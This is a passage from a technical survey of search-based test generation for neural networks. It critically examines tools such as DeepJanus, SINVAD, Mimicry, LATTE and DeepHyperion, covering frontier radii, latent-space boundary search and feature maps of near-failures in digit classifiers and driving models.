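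The figure of 1 in 142 also doesn't mean that the good driver has almost no failures on valid roads. The mutation checks don't include the bend guideline, so the search could concentrate on illegally tight bends, where failures are easy to find. The archive ignores validity too. DeepJanus discards a valid pair if it lies close to an archived invalid pair whose members are closer together. A tester who only cares about valid roads should add the guideline to the mutation checks. An empty archive would then be much better evidence that the car is safe.

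### The frontier radius

Riccio and Tonella summarise the size of a frontier by its radius, the average distance of its members from a reference input $\Omega$:

$$\text{radius}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{m \in S} \text{dist}(m, \Omega)$$

The inner radius uses the members that the system handles correctly, and the outer radius uses the ones it fails on. The reference for roads is a straight road. For digits, it is the same digit printed in Freestyle Script, a font that resembles handwriting. The digit experiment used 5s, with ten runs per classifier and 100 seeds in each run.

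The outer radius of the good classifier was 2.6% larger than that of the poor one. With standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.08 over the ten runs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in the search ($p < 0.001$). But all the runs tested the same two networks. Retraining the good classifier from a different random start might also change its radius, and the experiment didn't measure that effect.

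The driving results are less clear. The inner radii differ significantly ($p = 0.018$), but the difference in outer radii doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold ($p = 0.093$). Riccio and Tonella describe both differences as significant.

The 2.6% gap understates the difference between the classifiers because the radius includes how far the handwritten 5s were from the printed 5 before the search changed them. Riccio and Tonella don't report this starting distance, but their DLFuzz results allow a rough guess. DLFuzz made small pixel changes to the same seeds, and its failing images ended up about 9.9 from the reference. If the seeds started near there, DeepJanus added about 0.7 for the good classifier and 0.4 for the poor one, a substantial difference. These figures are approximate because distances between images don't simply add up. Measuring each failing digit from its own seed would have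 made this estimate unnecessary.

The choice of seeds could also have biased the comparison. DeepJanus only starts from digits that the tested classifier gets right, and a poor classifier probably gets fewer of the odd-looking ones right. The poor classifier's seeds might therefore be closer to the printed digit, which would shrink its radius before the search begins. The DLFuzz result is evidence against this bias, since DLFuzz used the same seeds and the poor classifier's radius was no smaller.

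Riccio and Tonella tried other reference inputs and reached the same conclusions. They don't report trying other distance measures, though that choice matters at least as much because pixel distance poorly matches what people see. Because the radius is an average, it also obscures the most worrying cases. A frontier with one failure very close to an ordinary 5 can have the same radius as a frontier with no failure that close, so a tester should report the smallest distances as well.

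### The comparison with DLFuzz

DLFuzz follows the network's gradients to find pixel changes that cause an error, while also trying to activate more of its neurons. Unlike DeepJanus, it needs access to the network's internals. It works on one stored image at a time, so it can't show whether a steering error would take the car out of its lane. Riccio and Tonella could therefore compare the two tools only on digits.

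DLFuzz's radii did not differ significantly between the two classifiers ($p = 0.39$), so only the DeepJanus radius distinguished them. This is the most convincing part of the comparison.

They also conclude that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly because its radius is larger for both classifiers, but a larger radius doesn't imply more thorough exploration. A tool could return a hundred nearly identical digits, all far from the reference, and get a large radius while covering almost none of the frontier. For a fixed classifier, a smaller radius means that the tool found failures closer to an ordinary digit, which is what a robustness tester wants. DeepJanus probably produces more varied failures, since it rewards sparseness, but to show this they would have to measure the distances between the failures.

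Riccio and Tonella's claim that DeepJanus images look more realistic than DLFuzz's is plausible. In their examples, DLFuzz's images look like blurred, noisy copies of the seed, while DeepJanus's look like handwriting. However, the crowdworkers saw only DeepJanus images, so the comparison is based on Riccio and Tonella's own inspection.

### Later uses

Other researchers have since run DeepJanus on new systems, with weaker results. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) reports a test on a network that labels every pixel of a simulated street scene. Most of the failures DeepJanus found involved distant cars that covered only a few pixels, and the researchers considered these failures irrelevant to driving. They blame the search for pairs for this result. Presumably a slight change is enough to make a distant car disappear from the network's output, so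 close pairs are easy to find.

The same researchers then added a generative network that made the simulator's images look like photographs before they reached the tested network. With this change, DeepJanus found milder failures. The median overlap between the predicted and true car pixels rose from 0.74 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. On a second network, which labels Martian terrain, it rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of the failures in the original searches therefore depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. For the Martian network, the researchers attribute this to a crude simulator.

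*DeepMetis* (2021) offers some evidence that frontier inputs are useful. It created faulty versions of a digit classifier, for example by retraining it on only 10% of its training data, and measured how well a test set could detect them. It weakened the MNIST test set by keeping only the images the classifier was fully confident about, which gave an average detection score of 2%. Adding the correctly classified members of DeepJanus's pairs, about eight images per run, raised the score to 61%.

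That is a lot for eight images, but the full test set had already scored 100%, so DeepJanus only replaced some of the difficult images that the researchers had removed. On a second network, which predicts where an eye is looking, DeepJanus added 76 images per run but raised the score only from 29% to 33%.

### Choosing settings and spotting a bad run

Riccio and Tonella arrived at their settings after a few preliminary runs:

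| Setting | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the population | 100 | 12 |
| Rounds | 4,000 | 100 |
| Size of one mutation | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Weight $k$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Archive threshold $t_a$ | 4 | 35 |
| Pairs replaced per round, at most | 10 | 2 |

These numbers depend on the units of distance and don't carry over to other inputs. For $k$, they suggest starting at 1 and lowering it if the archive stays small. For $t_a$, they suggest finding the smallest distance between any two inputs in a diverse random set, choosing a threshold above that and adjusting it until the archive has a useful size. The researchers who tested the street-scene network set the equivalent threshold in their own tool to the median distance between 1,000 random images.

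The search budget depends almost entirely on how long the system takes to run. Evolving twelve pairs over 100 rounds requires at least 1,200 simulated drives, while the digit settings require around 400,000 classifications. In the *DeepMetis* experiments, a DeepJanus run took about 9 minutes for digits on a laptop and 86 minutes for rendered eye images on a desktop machine.

More rounds aren't always better, because neither fitness score keeps a pair close to its seed. *XMutant* (2025) applied DeepJanus's random mutations on their own, and the classifier had got 6% of digits wrong after 100 mutations and 70% after 1,000. But as the mutations accumulated, an automated check accepted fewer of these failures as plausible digits, with a steep decline after about 200 mutations. When the researchers instead used heat maps of the classifier's attention to choose which point to move and where, the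 classifier got up to 77% of digits wrong within 200 mutations, and about 95% of the failing images passed the check. Unlike random mutation, this method requires access to the network's internals.

The clearest sign of a bad run is a tiny archive. The eight images per run in the *DeepMetis* experiments are too few to support a stable radius. A small archive could mean that the system is good, that $t_a$ is too high, or that the budget is too small. Lowering $t_a$ and running for longer with new seeds should help distinguish these causes.

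A large archive can also cover very little if most of its pairs descend from one seed. A tester should record the seed behind every pair and report how many different seeds appear. *DeepMetis* addresses this in its digit archive by making a new image compete with the archived images from the same seed. It also starts from seeds that are as different as possible.

Inspecting the pairs themselves is also useful. A pair whose members are far apart gives little information about where the behaviour changes. If nearly all the failures share an irrelevant feature, like the distant cars, the input model or the mutation checks need a new constraint. A comparison of two networks should use the same $k$, $t_a$ and budget for both, and only seeds that both handle correctly, since differences in any of these can change the radius even if the networks don't differ.

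## Searching for boundary inputs with a generative model

DeepJanus needs a hand-built description of each kind of input, and nobody has one for photographs. A generative network can replace that description. It learns from example images to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a new image of the same kind. The space of all codes is the network's latent space. A test generator changes the code, the network produces an image from it, and the classifier labels the image.

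Using a generative model keeps the search away from random noise, but it also limits the search to the parts of the decision boundary that run through images the model can generate.

### SINVAD: random changes to the code

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code in this space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. For MNIST, each code had 400 numbers, while each image had 784 pixels.

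"Boundary Value Testing of Neural Networks" checks that the latent space helps by running the same simple search on pixels and on latent codes. Both searches look for an image that is unusual for the classifier by a set amount. Both reach that target, but the pixel search returns static, while the latent code search returns something like a digit.

To find boundary images, SINVAD starts from a test image $i_0$ and minimises

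$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier gives } i \text{ and } i_0 \text{ the same class} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the encoder. Among the images that change the classifier's answer, the one whose code is closest to the original wins.

Every image that keeps its original class gets the same infinite score, so the scores don't indicate where the boundary lies until a candidate crosses it. SINVAD creates its first candidates by adding random noise to the seed's code. This noise is about as large as the normal spread of the codes, so the first candidates are far from the seed, and the search then moves back towards it.

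Kang and colleagues checked how close SINVAD's digits were to the decision boundary by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the classifier's scores varied. The variation was 0.75 for these digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. This is weak evidence, because the scores might also vary a lot for a strange image far from the boundary.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of the search's value. They trained digit classifiers with a growing share of the labels for 0 and 1 mixed up, then counted how often SINVAD could turn one digit into an image that the classifier labelled as the other. The success rate rose steadily with the share of bad labels, while the error on the test set barely changed until many labels were wrong. The boundary search therefore detected the training fault at a smaller share of bad labels than the test set did, although the fault was planted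 and affected only one pair of digits.

### Mimicry: mixing two classes layer by layer

Weißl and colleagues' tool, Mimicry, uses the classifier's scores to choose a search direction. Its images come from StyleGAN, a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. StyleGAN's code has several layers, and in one version the first three mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

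A search between two digits goes like this:

1. StyleGAN draws an image of a chosen class, say "5". If the classifier disagrees, Mimicry discards the image and draws another.
2. Mimicry takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target, say "6", and draws a code for that class.
3. It mixes the two codes with a separate weight $\kappa$ for each layer: $w' = \kappa\, w_5 + (1-\kappa)\, w_6$.
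4. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the two classes score about equally. If another class becomes a closer rival along the way, the target can change.

For a blue car and a white truck, giving the car a weight of 0.9 in the early layers and 0.1 in the last ones should produce something shaped like the car with the truck's colours.

The search minimises the imbalance between the score of the original class, $p_a$, and that of its rival, $p_b$:

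$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{|p_a - p_b|}{p_a + p_b}$$

Scores of 0.50 and 0.30 give 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and scores of 0.42 and 0.38 give 0.05. Weißl and colleagues intend the denominator to favour pairs that hold most of the total score, but it has no effect on an exact tie. The false tie from earlier, with two classes at 0.1 and a third at 0.8, therefore gets 0, the best possible value.

The search also rewards novelty, measured by how much the mixing weights differ from earlier ones, but different weights don't guarantee different-looking images. On CIFAR-10, the novelty reward pushed many weights towards 0 or 1, so Mimicry mostly swapped whole layers instead of blending them.

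### What people saw in the images

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ten animal classes from ImageNet. Each tool produced ten candidates per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions per candidate.

They measured boundary distance as the distance between the classifier's full list of scores and a perfect tie, in which two classes score 0.5 each. This measure reveals the false tie above, which is 0.98 away, while the imbalance does not. Mimicry's candidates were closer to the boundary than SINVAD's on all five datasets, although the difference on MNIST could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.28$).

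The escape ratio is the share of candidates whose original class is no longer among the classifier's top two. The last three columns are based on responses from about 20 people per dataset, who selected every class they recognised in an image. Each cell lists Mimicry's result first and SINVAD's second.

| Dataset | Escape ratio | Seconds per 15,000 predictions | Saw any listed class | Saw the original class | Saw the target class |
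|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 / 0.01 | 79 / 3 | 0.965 / 0.790 | 0.460 / 0.360 | 0.422 / 0.268 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 / 0.05 | 77 / 3 | 0.944 / 0.757 | 0.417 / 0.272 | 0.280 / 0.210 |
| SVHN | 0.01 / 0.23 | 78 / 4 | 0.865 / 0.673 | 0.240 / 0.134 | 0.325 / 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 0.30 | 81 / 5 | 0.803 / 0.589 | 0.470 / 0.255 | 0.089 / 0.120 |
| ImageNet | 0.07 / 0.59 | 413 / 8 | 0.711 / 0.707 | 0.188 / 0.243 | 0.064 / 0.064 |

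SINVAD is much faster, but it fails to preserve the original class on harder datasets. It shrinks its mutations when it makes no progress and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped as early as its settings allowed, and many of its images are blurred copies of the seed. The human evaluation results are rough for both tools because people rated only ten images per tool on each dataset.

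On MNIST, people saw the original digit about as often as the target digit, which matches the even split in the classifier's scores. If the individual images also look ambiguous to people, the classifier's uncertainty is not a fault. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class about five times as often as the target, although the classifier scored the two about equally. This is better evidence of a weakness, because the decision boundary seems to lie too close to the original class, as it did for network A.

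The ImageNet result is the most troubling. Mimicry kept the original class in the classifier's top two for 93% of the candidates, but people saw the original or target class only about 25% of the time. They saw no listed class 29% of the time and only some other class the remaining 46%.

The imbalance formula doesn't measure what an image looks like, so a search can satisfy it with an image that belongs to neither class. If people see no class in the image, it lies outside the validity domain and the classifier has no correct answer. If they clearly see a third class, both of the classifier's top answers are wrong, but Mimicry would report this real failure as a boundary between the other two classes.

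Some of the 46% may be the raters' mistakes. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, and many people can't tell a tiger shark from a great white. StyleGAN may also generate poor images of sharks even without mixing. Weißl and colleagues didn't have people rate unmixed images, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in validity from 0.965 to 0.711 comes from Mimicry's search.

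### Moving codes towards the average

StyleGAN users often trade variety for realism with truncation, which moves each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 1$ the code doesn't change, and with $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Merabishvili and colleagues tested how this affects a boundary search, replacing Mimicry's evolutionary search with a binary search for the smallest mix that changes the classifier's answer. They collected 25 pairs for each setting, and two people judged whether the misclassified image in each pair was still a valid example of the original class.

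| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images out of 25, no truncation | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| Valid images out of 25, $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Diversity, no truncation | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.424 |
| Diversity, $\psi = 0.6$ | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.383 |
| Seeds tried, no truncation | 504 | 431 | 275 |
| Seeds tried, $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 392 | 158 |

Diversity here is the average perceptual difference between two valid images. Truncation clearly helped on MNIST, though it somewhat reduced diversity. The gain of four images on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. The two judges also knew which class each image was supposed to show, which may have made them more generous.

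Merabishvili and colleagues report that truncation also raises the fault rate on MNIST, from 2.2% to 4.4%. But this rate is the number of valid images divided by the number of seeds tried (11/504 and 20/455). Every image counted already changes the classifier's prediction, so the rate combines validity with search effort and isn't separate evidence about faults.

They also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each seed until the image passed an automatic check. On MNIST, this produced 15 valid failures from only 161 seeds. On CIFAR-10, it produced 13 from 255 seeds, which was hardly better than using no truncation.

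Truncation can find failures without any mixing. The simplest method lowers $\psi$ in steps until the classifier's answer changes. On FashionMNIST, it found 25 failures from only 93 seeds, and the judges accepted all 25. In one MNIST example, the classifier gave the expected answer for an unreadable image, then misclassified the image after truncation made it a readable digit.

### LATTE: one step towards another class

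Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the feedback from the classifier. Their tool, LATTE, encodes a seed and picks an anchor, an image from another class. It moves the seed's code three tenths of the way towards the anchor's code. It then rounds the result to the nearest entries in a learned list of codes and decodes it. Each anchor gives a new direction, and they used 10,000 per seed.

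Without repeated refinement, LATTE is fast. On one MNIST classifier, it took 8.7 seconds for 10,000 images, compared with 38.3 seconds for Mimicry and 11.8 for SINVAD. It also found 2,982 failures, more than Mimicry's 2,451 and SINVAD's 322. On an ImageNet classifier, LATTE found 6,284 failures, Mimicry 5,429 and SINVAD 815.

However, Duan and colleagues count any change from the classifier's answer on the seed as a failure, and nobody checked whether the seed's label was still correct for the new image. A step towards an image of a 6 can turn a 5 into a 6. They do show that LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds than Mimicry's, with an average distance of 0.11 against 0.16 on MNIST, as measured by a separate vision network, but an image can be close to its seed and still need a different label.

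Encoding and decoding can also alter an image, so some seeds' labels might change without any step towards the anchor. A tester can check for this by decoding each seed's unchanged code and discarding the seeds whose label changes.

When Duan and colleagues raised the step size from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of failures levelled off once the step reached about 0.3 or 0.4, but the distance from the seed kept growing. A fixed step can also go well past the decision boundary. To get a close frontier pair, a tester could take a LATTE failure and repeatedly halve the distance between its code and the seed's, which takes one prediction per halving.

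### Single features and diffusion models

Mimicry and LATTE change many features at once, so a tester can't easily tell which one affected the model's output. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, change one of StyleGAN's 9,088 channels at a time. They then use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether the change is relevant to the task. They tested classifiers that detect glasses with over 99% accuracy, and found that a change to the eyebrows or the lighting could sometimes change the classifier's answer. Changing someone's eyebrows doesn't change whether they are wearing glasses, so the correct label is much less open to dispute than it is for a mixture of two animals.

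Diffusion models can produce more convincing photographs than StyleGAN, but each image takes a long time to generate because they start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, estimate that Mimicry would need about 1,150 seconds per ImageNet test with a diffusion model. Their own tool, HyNeA, averages 64 to 98 seconds, depending on the classifier. It follows gradients from the classifier's output back through the diffusion model, so it needs only about 25 predictions per test, but it requires access to the classifier's internals.

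HyNeA searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class but that stays similar to the original. It stops when the classifier's answer changes, rather than looking for an image on which two classes score equally. People judged that 79% of its ImageNet images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry. This is weak evidence of how well Mimicry finds boundaries, because the researchers had replaced its balance and novelty scores with HyNeA's objectives.

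Other diffusion methods use the boundary for different purposes. *BOOD* (2025) moves an image's features across the decision boundary and generates an image from them, to create examples of unfamiliar inputs rather than tests. *NatADiff* (2025) steers generation towards natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong.

Even a well-guided search may find only a small part of the region where a network fails. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) tested this on mathematical functions whose right answers were known. Its tool, ATLAS, builds an approximate map of the failures and samples along the edge of the failing region and inside it. The failing region filled 5% of a 100-dimensional space. On two of the functions, the map built from 650 queries covered at most 23% of that region, and at least 40% of the points it marked as failures were not failures. SINVAD's digit codes have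 four times as many dimensions, so a few hundred boundary images probably leave most of that space unexplored.

### Choosing what to change

Tests of camera noise and other small disturbances still need pixel changes, because a generative model would redraw the whole image and hide the effect of the disturbance.

For inputs with a simple structure, a hand-built model is usually worth the effort. Human raters still saw the original digit in 69% of DeepJanus's MNIST images, compared with 46% of Mimicry's and 36% of SINVAD's. A hand-built model also lets the tester enforce rules, such as a minimum bend radius, which is hard to do with a latent code.

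For photographs, a generative model is often the only practical choice. Mimicry suits a tester who wants to examine the boundary between two specific classes, and LATTE suits one who wants many candidates quickly and can have people check them. But Mimicry needs a second class to mix in. In the HyNeA experiments, a modified version of Mimicry changed the classifier's prediction for only 1% of face attributes, such as whether a person is smiling.

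The generator's training data matters as much as the search method. Mimicry's StyleGAN learns from the same dataset as the classifier, so if that dataset has no images of sharks at night, the classifier may fail on them and the generator will probably never produce one. Chen and colleagues start from generators trained on larger, more varied datasets, which should reduce this problem. Before searching, a tester should have people label a sample of the generator's unmodified images. If they can't recognise those, they are unlikely to recognise the boundary images either.

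## Mapping near-failures over interpretable features

A boundary search returns many images or roads, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. If a classifier misreads two hundred generated 5s, its developers will want to know whether most of them are thin, tilted or broken into pieces. A feature map sorts the inputs during the search. Each axis measures a feature that people can recognise, and each cell holds the worst-performing input found with that combination of features.

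### Keeping the worst input in each cell

Most feature maps come from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Researchers call this kind of method illumination search, because it shows how a system performs across the whole grid instead of returning only the worst input overall. SETBVE fills its grid for ordinary software in much the same way, and *DéjàQ* (2026) uses the algorithm to evolve training problems for language models. It works like this:

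1. Choose the features and divide each one into intervals, which together form a grid.
2. Place some starting inputs in their cells.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its input.
4. Measure the mutant's features to find its cell, and run the system on it to get its fitness.
5. Store the mutant if its cell is empty or if it performs worse than the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the time runs out.

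Suppose a tester maps handwritten 5s by boldness and lean, with three intervals each. The search starts from a thin, upright 5 with a margin of 0.90 and a bold, right-leaning 5 with a margin of 0.95. Six iterations might then go as follows (the margins are invented):

| Iteration | Parent | Mutant's cell | Mutant's margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin, upright (0.90) | thin, left | 0.60 | stored, cell was empty |
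| 2 | bold, right (0.95) | bold, right | 0.97 | discarded |
| 3 | thin, left (0.60) | thin, left | 0.20 | replaces 0.60 |
| 4 | thin, upright (0.90) | medium, upright | 0.85 | stored, cell was empty |
| 5 | thin, left (0.20) | thin, left | −0.10 | replaces 0.20 |
| 6 | thin, left (−0.10) | medium, left | 0.15 | stored, cell was empty |

The map now looks like this:

| | Left | Upright | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
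| **Thin** | −0.10 | 0.90 | empty |
| **Medium** | 0.15 | 0.85 | empty |
| **Bold** | empty | empty | 0.95 |

The search has found one failure and a near-failure next to it. An ordinary evolutionary search would now spend most of its time on thin, left-leaning 5s. MAP-Elites is just as likely to pick the bold 5 for its next parent, even though that image is far from the decision boundary. The map doesn't show why four cells are still empty.

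*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) was the first to test neural networks this way. It reuses DeepJanus's input models and measures fitness by the margin for digits and the distance to the lane edge for roads.

### Choosing the axes

Because a map's usefulness depends on its axes, Zohdinasab and her co-authors devised a procedure for choosing them. First, people look through a sample of inputs, name the features they notice and rate each input on a five-point scale. After a small pilot, they meet to settle disagreements and add any features they missed. They then rate a larger sample. Finally, the researchers write several candidate metrics for each feature and keep the one that correlates best with the ratings, if the correlation is statistically significant.

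Three of the researchers rated 630 digits, and four rated 440 roads:

| Inputs | Feature people rated | Best metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Boldness | Number of pixels brighter than mid-grey | 0.67 |
| Digits | Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Digits | Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | 0.43 |
| Digits | Smoothness | Average angle of the traced curves | 0.05 |
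| Roads | Smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 0.58 |
| Roads | Complexity | Number of turns sharper than 5° | 0.63 |
| Roads | Orientation | Number of 10° sectors the road points into | 0.66 |

They dropped the smoothness of digits, since its correlation of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Two raters in the pilot also disagreed about smoothness, differing by more than one point on about a third of the images.

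With about 600 images, any correlation above roughly 0.08 would be statistically significant, so significance is a weak test here. The rotation metric has a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings, which means it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in them. Many digits that the map places in a left-leaning column may not look left-leaning to a person.

For the car, the researchers also used two behavioural features, which they could only measure during the drive. One is the car's average distance from the middle of its lane, and the other is how much its steering angle varies.

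During the search, DeepHyperion multiplies each feature value $f_i$ by a constant $\alpha_i$ and rounds down to get a coordinate:

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a digit with 83 bright pixels goes into row 8. The map grows whenever a mutant falls outside the current range. To compare maps, the researchers rescale them to a fixed number of cells per axis, $G$:

$$x_i' = \left\lfloor G \cdot \frac{f_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i} \right\rfloor$$

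Each axis has up to 25 cells, so a two-feature map has up to 625. The minimum and maximum of each axis come from all runs of all tools, so a given cell covers the same feature values on every map.

### How many failures the maps contain

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion, DeepJanus and DLFuzz 30 times each on MNIST, for an hour per run, starting from images of the digit 5. On BeamNG, they ran DeepHyperion and DeepJanus 10 times each, with a budget of ten hours. They then placed every tool's results on the same maps.

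They counted the cells containing at least one input (filled cells) and those containing at least one failure (mapped misbehaviours). On digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With rotation and boldness as axes, it led the next best tool by more than 250 cells. On roads, it did best with the two behavioural features, filling 112 cells on average and finding failures in 53, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

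The gap in total failures is even larger:

| Average failures per run | DeepHyperion | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, by rotation and boldness | 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Digits, by discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 | 43 | 111 |
| Digits, by rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 | 43 | 111 |
| Roads, depending on the axes | 140–213 | 5.2 | not applicable |

These totals aren't directly comparable. DeepJanus returns only its thinned archive, so it might have generated and discarded hundreds of other failing 5s. DeepHyperion has no such distance rule, so its total can include many very similar images. Thinning also limits the cell count, because 43 failures can't occupy more than 43 cells.

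Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, reports a fairer comparison between DeepJanus and DeepHyperion-CS, an improved version of DeepHyperion. This comparison also counts the inputs that DeepJanus generated but didn't return. On digits, DeepHyperion-CS still found failures in more cells for every pair of features, but on roads, DeepJanus matched it on two of the three pairs. Much of DeepHyperion's apparent advantage on roads therefore came from counting only the inputs that DeepJanus returned. As with SETBVE and AutoBVA, the comparison still favours the tool built to fill the grid.

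The researchers also measured how spread out the failures were. For each failing cell, they counted the grid steps to the farthest other failing cell, then averaged these distances. DeepHyperion scored significantly higher than the other tools on all three digit maps and higher than DeepJanus on four of the five road maps. But a tool can score high on this measure after finding very few failures. On a 25-by-25 map, two failures in opposite corners score 48, while a map with a failure in every cell scores about 36. Testers should therefore report the measure together with the number of failing cells.

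### Which cells fail most often

One failure in a cell could be a fluke, so DeepHyperion also estimates a misbehaviour probability for each cell. This is the share of inputs generated for the cell, including those the search later discarded, that caused a failure. The search mutates parents it has already pushed towards failure, so this share doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in use.

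A share based on a few inputs can be badly wrong. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore flag a cell only if the share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its Wilson confidence interval is above 0.65. For a share $p$ of $n$ inputs, the lower end is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here is what the rule does at that level:

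| Failures | Share | Lower end | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.65 (just under) | no |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | no |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes |

The rule flags a cell with 18 failures out of 20 inputs but not one with 9 out of 10, although the failure rate is 90% in both. A cell needs at least eight inputs before the rule can flag it.

The Wilson interval assumes independent inputs, which is a poor assumption here. Twenty inputs in a cell might all descend from the same odd-looking 5, which would make them more like one observation than twenty. The rule is a sensible filter, but the interval understates the real uncertainty.

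On digits, every map had several flagged regions. The classifier usually failed on thin 5s that leaned left or were broken, and it also had trouble with bold 5s in which part of the stroke closed into a circle. Some of these may not be real faults. A 5 with a closed loop can be a good 6, as in the sequence of eleven images earlier. The boldness axis in the 2024 maps starts at zero bright pixels, so some of the thin digits may be too faint to read. Nobody asked people to label the images in the flagged cells.

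On roads, the flagged cells lay where the car drove close to the lane edge and either changed its steering a lot or faced a very sharp turn. The researchers found no flagged region when they mapped the same kind of search by two properties of the road itself, the number of turns and the tightest bend. They suggest that behavioural features may better describe the conditions for failure.

That is true in a sense but partly circular, because a car that spends the whole drive near the edge of its lane is more likely to leave it. The finding describes how the car fails but doesn't help a developer identify which roads to worry about.

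The searches over road properties found 143 failures per run on average, so their map was probably blank because safe and unsafe roads shared the same cells. For example, two roads can both have six turns and the same tightest bend, but one might enter that bend from a long straight and the other from a turn in the opposite direction. If the car fails only on the second kind, neither axis separates them, and the cell's share stays below 0.8.

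### Steering the search around the map

DeepHyperion-CS changes how the search picks parents. It gives each stored input a contribution score, which is the number of its mutants that were added to the map divided by the number of times the search has picked it. An input picked four times that produced three successful mutants scores 0.75. New inputs start at 1, so they have a good chance of being picked early. Half the time the search favours inputs with high scores, and otherwise it picks at random as before.

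It also caps the fitness at −0.1. Without a cap, the search would keep replacing one misclassified 5 with another that is slightly more wrong, which adds little to the map.

With these changes, the tool found failures in significantly more cells for five of the six pairs of features. The largest gain was on the map of rotation and discontinuity, with over 120 more failing cells. Many of these were in the region for strongly left-leaning digits, which the original DeepHyperion had left blank. A reader of the original map could have concluded that such digits didn't exist.

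Zohdinasab also compared the new maps with the training data. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in about 101 cells that contained no training images and in 61 cells where the classifier got every training image right. Correctly classifying all the training images in a cell is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can handle that combination of features.

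DeepAtash, another tool from the same thesis, searches for failures in one chosen cell. It tries to reduce the distance to that cell and the margin, while keeping its results different from each other. Zohdinasab tested it on three kinds of cell from the earlier maps: dark cells, which the rule had flagged; grey cells, where the system mostly behaved correctly; and white cells, which were empty.

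| Average failures inside the chosen digit cell | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Dark cells | 1.2–46.8 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Grey cells | 4.7–28.4 | 0.1–3.7 |
| White cells | 1.7–28.0 | 0 |

DeepAtash found failures in all three white digit cells and in three white cells on maps of film reviews. Zohdinasab chose white cells next to filled ones because cells further out were more likely to be impossible to fill. The results therefore show that white cells next to filled ones can contain many failures, but they provide little evidence about white cells further out.

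When Zohdinasab retrained the digit classifier on half of DeepAtash's failures, its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to at least 99%, and its accuracy on the ordinary test set also rose very slightly. The jump from 0% is less impressive than it sounds, because that half contained only images the classifier had failed on. Both halves also came from the same searches, so many images in one were probably near-copies of images in the other. A better test would use failures from a new search.

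### Maps with axes that nobody chose by hand

DeepHyperion needs experts to name the features and, like DeepJanus, a hand-built input model to vary them. DeepTheia, the last tool in the thesis, gets its features from a neural network and its new images from a diffusion model.

*TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) also avoids choosing features by hand. It compresses each existing input into a short list of numbers and groups similar lists into clusters, which form the regions of the map. It tries many ways of compressing and clustering, and keeps the one whose regions a separate network, used in place of a human judge, distinguishes most easily. It doesn't need access to the network under test, and it can sort inputs from any source.

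To test whether the regions were useful, the researchers planted faults in networks and checked which inputs exposed them. When they chose the right regions, 9% of the inputs exposed a fault every time, while a random selection of the same size did so 65% of the time. However, the clusters are unlabelled, so someone has to look through the inputs in "region 6", for example, to find out what they share.

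TopoMap's map of MNIST also differs substantially from DeepHyperion's. Both maps can be useful, but "thin and left-leaning" is only one possible description of where the classifier fails, because another set of axes would group the same failures differently.

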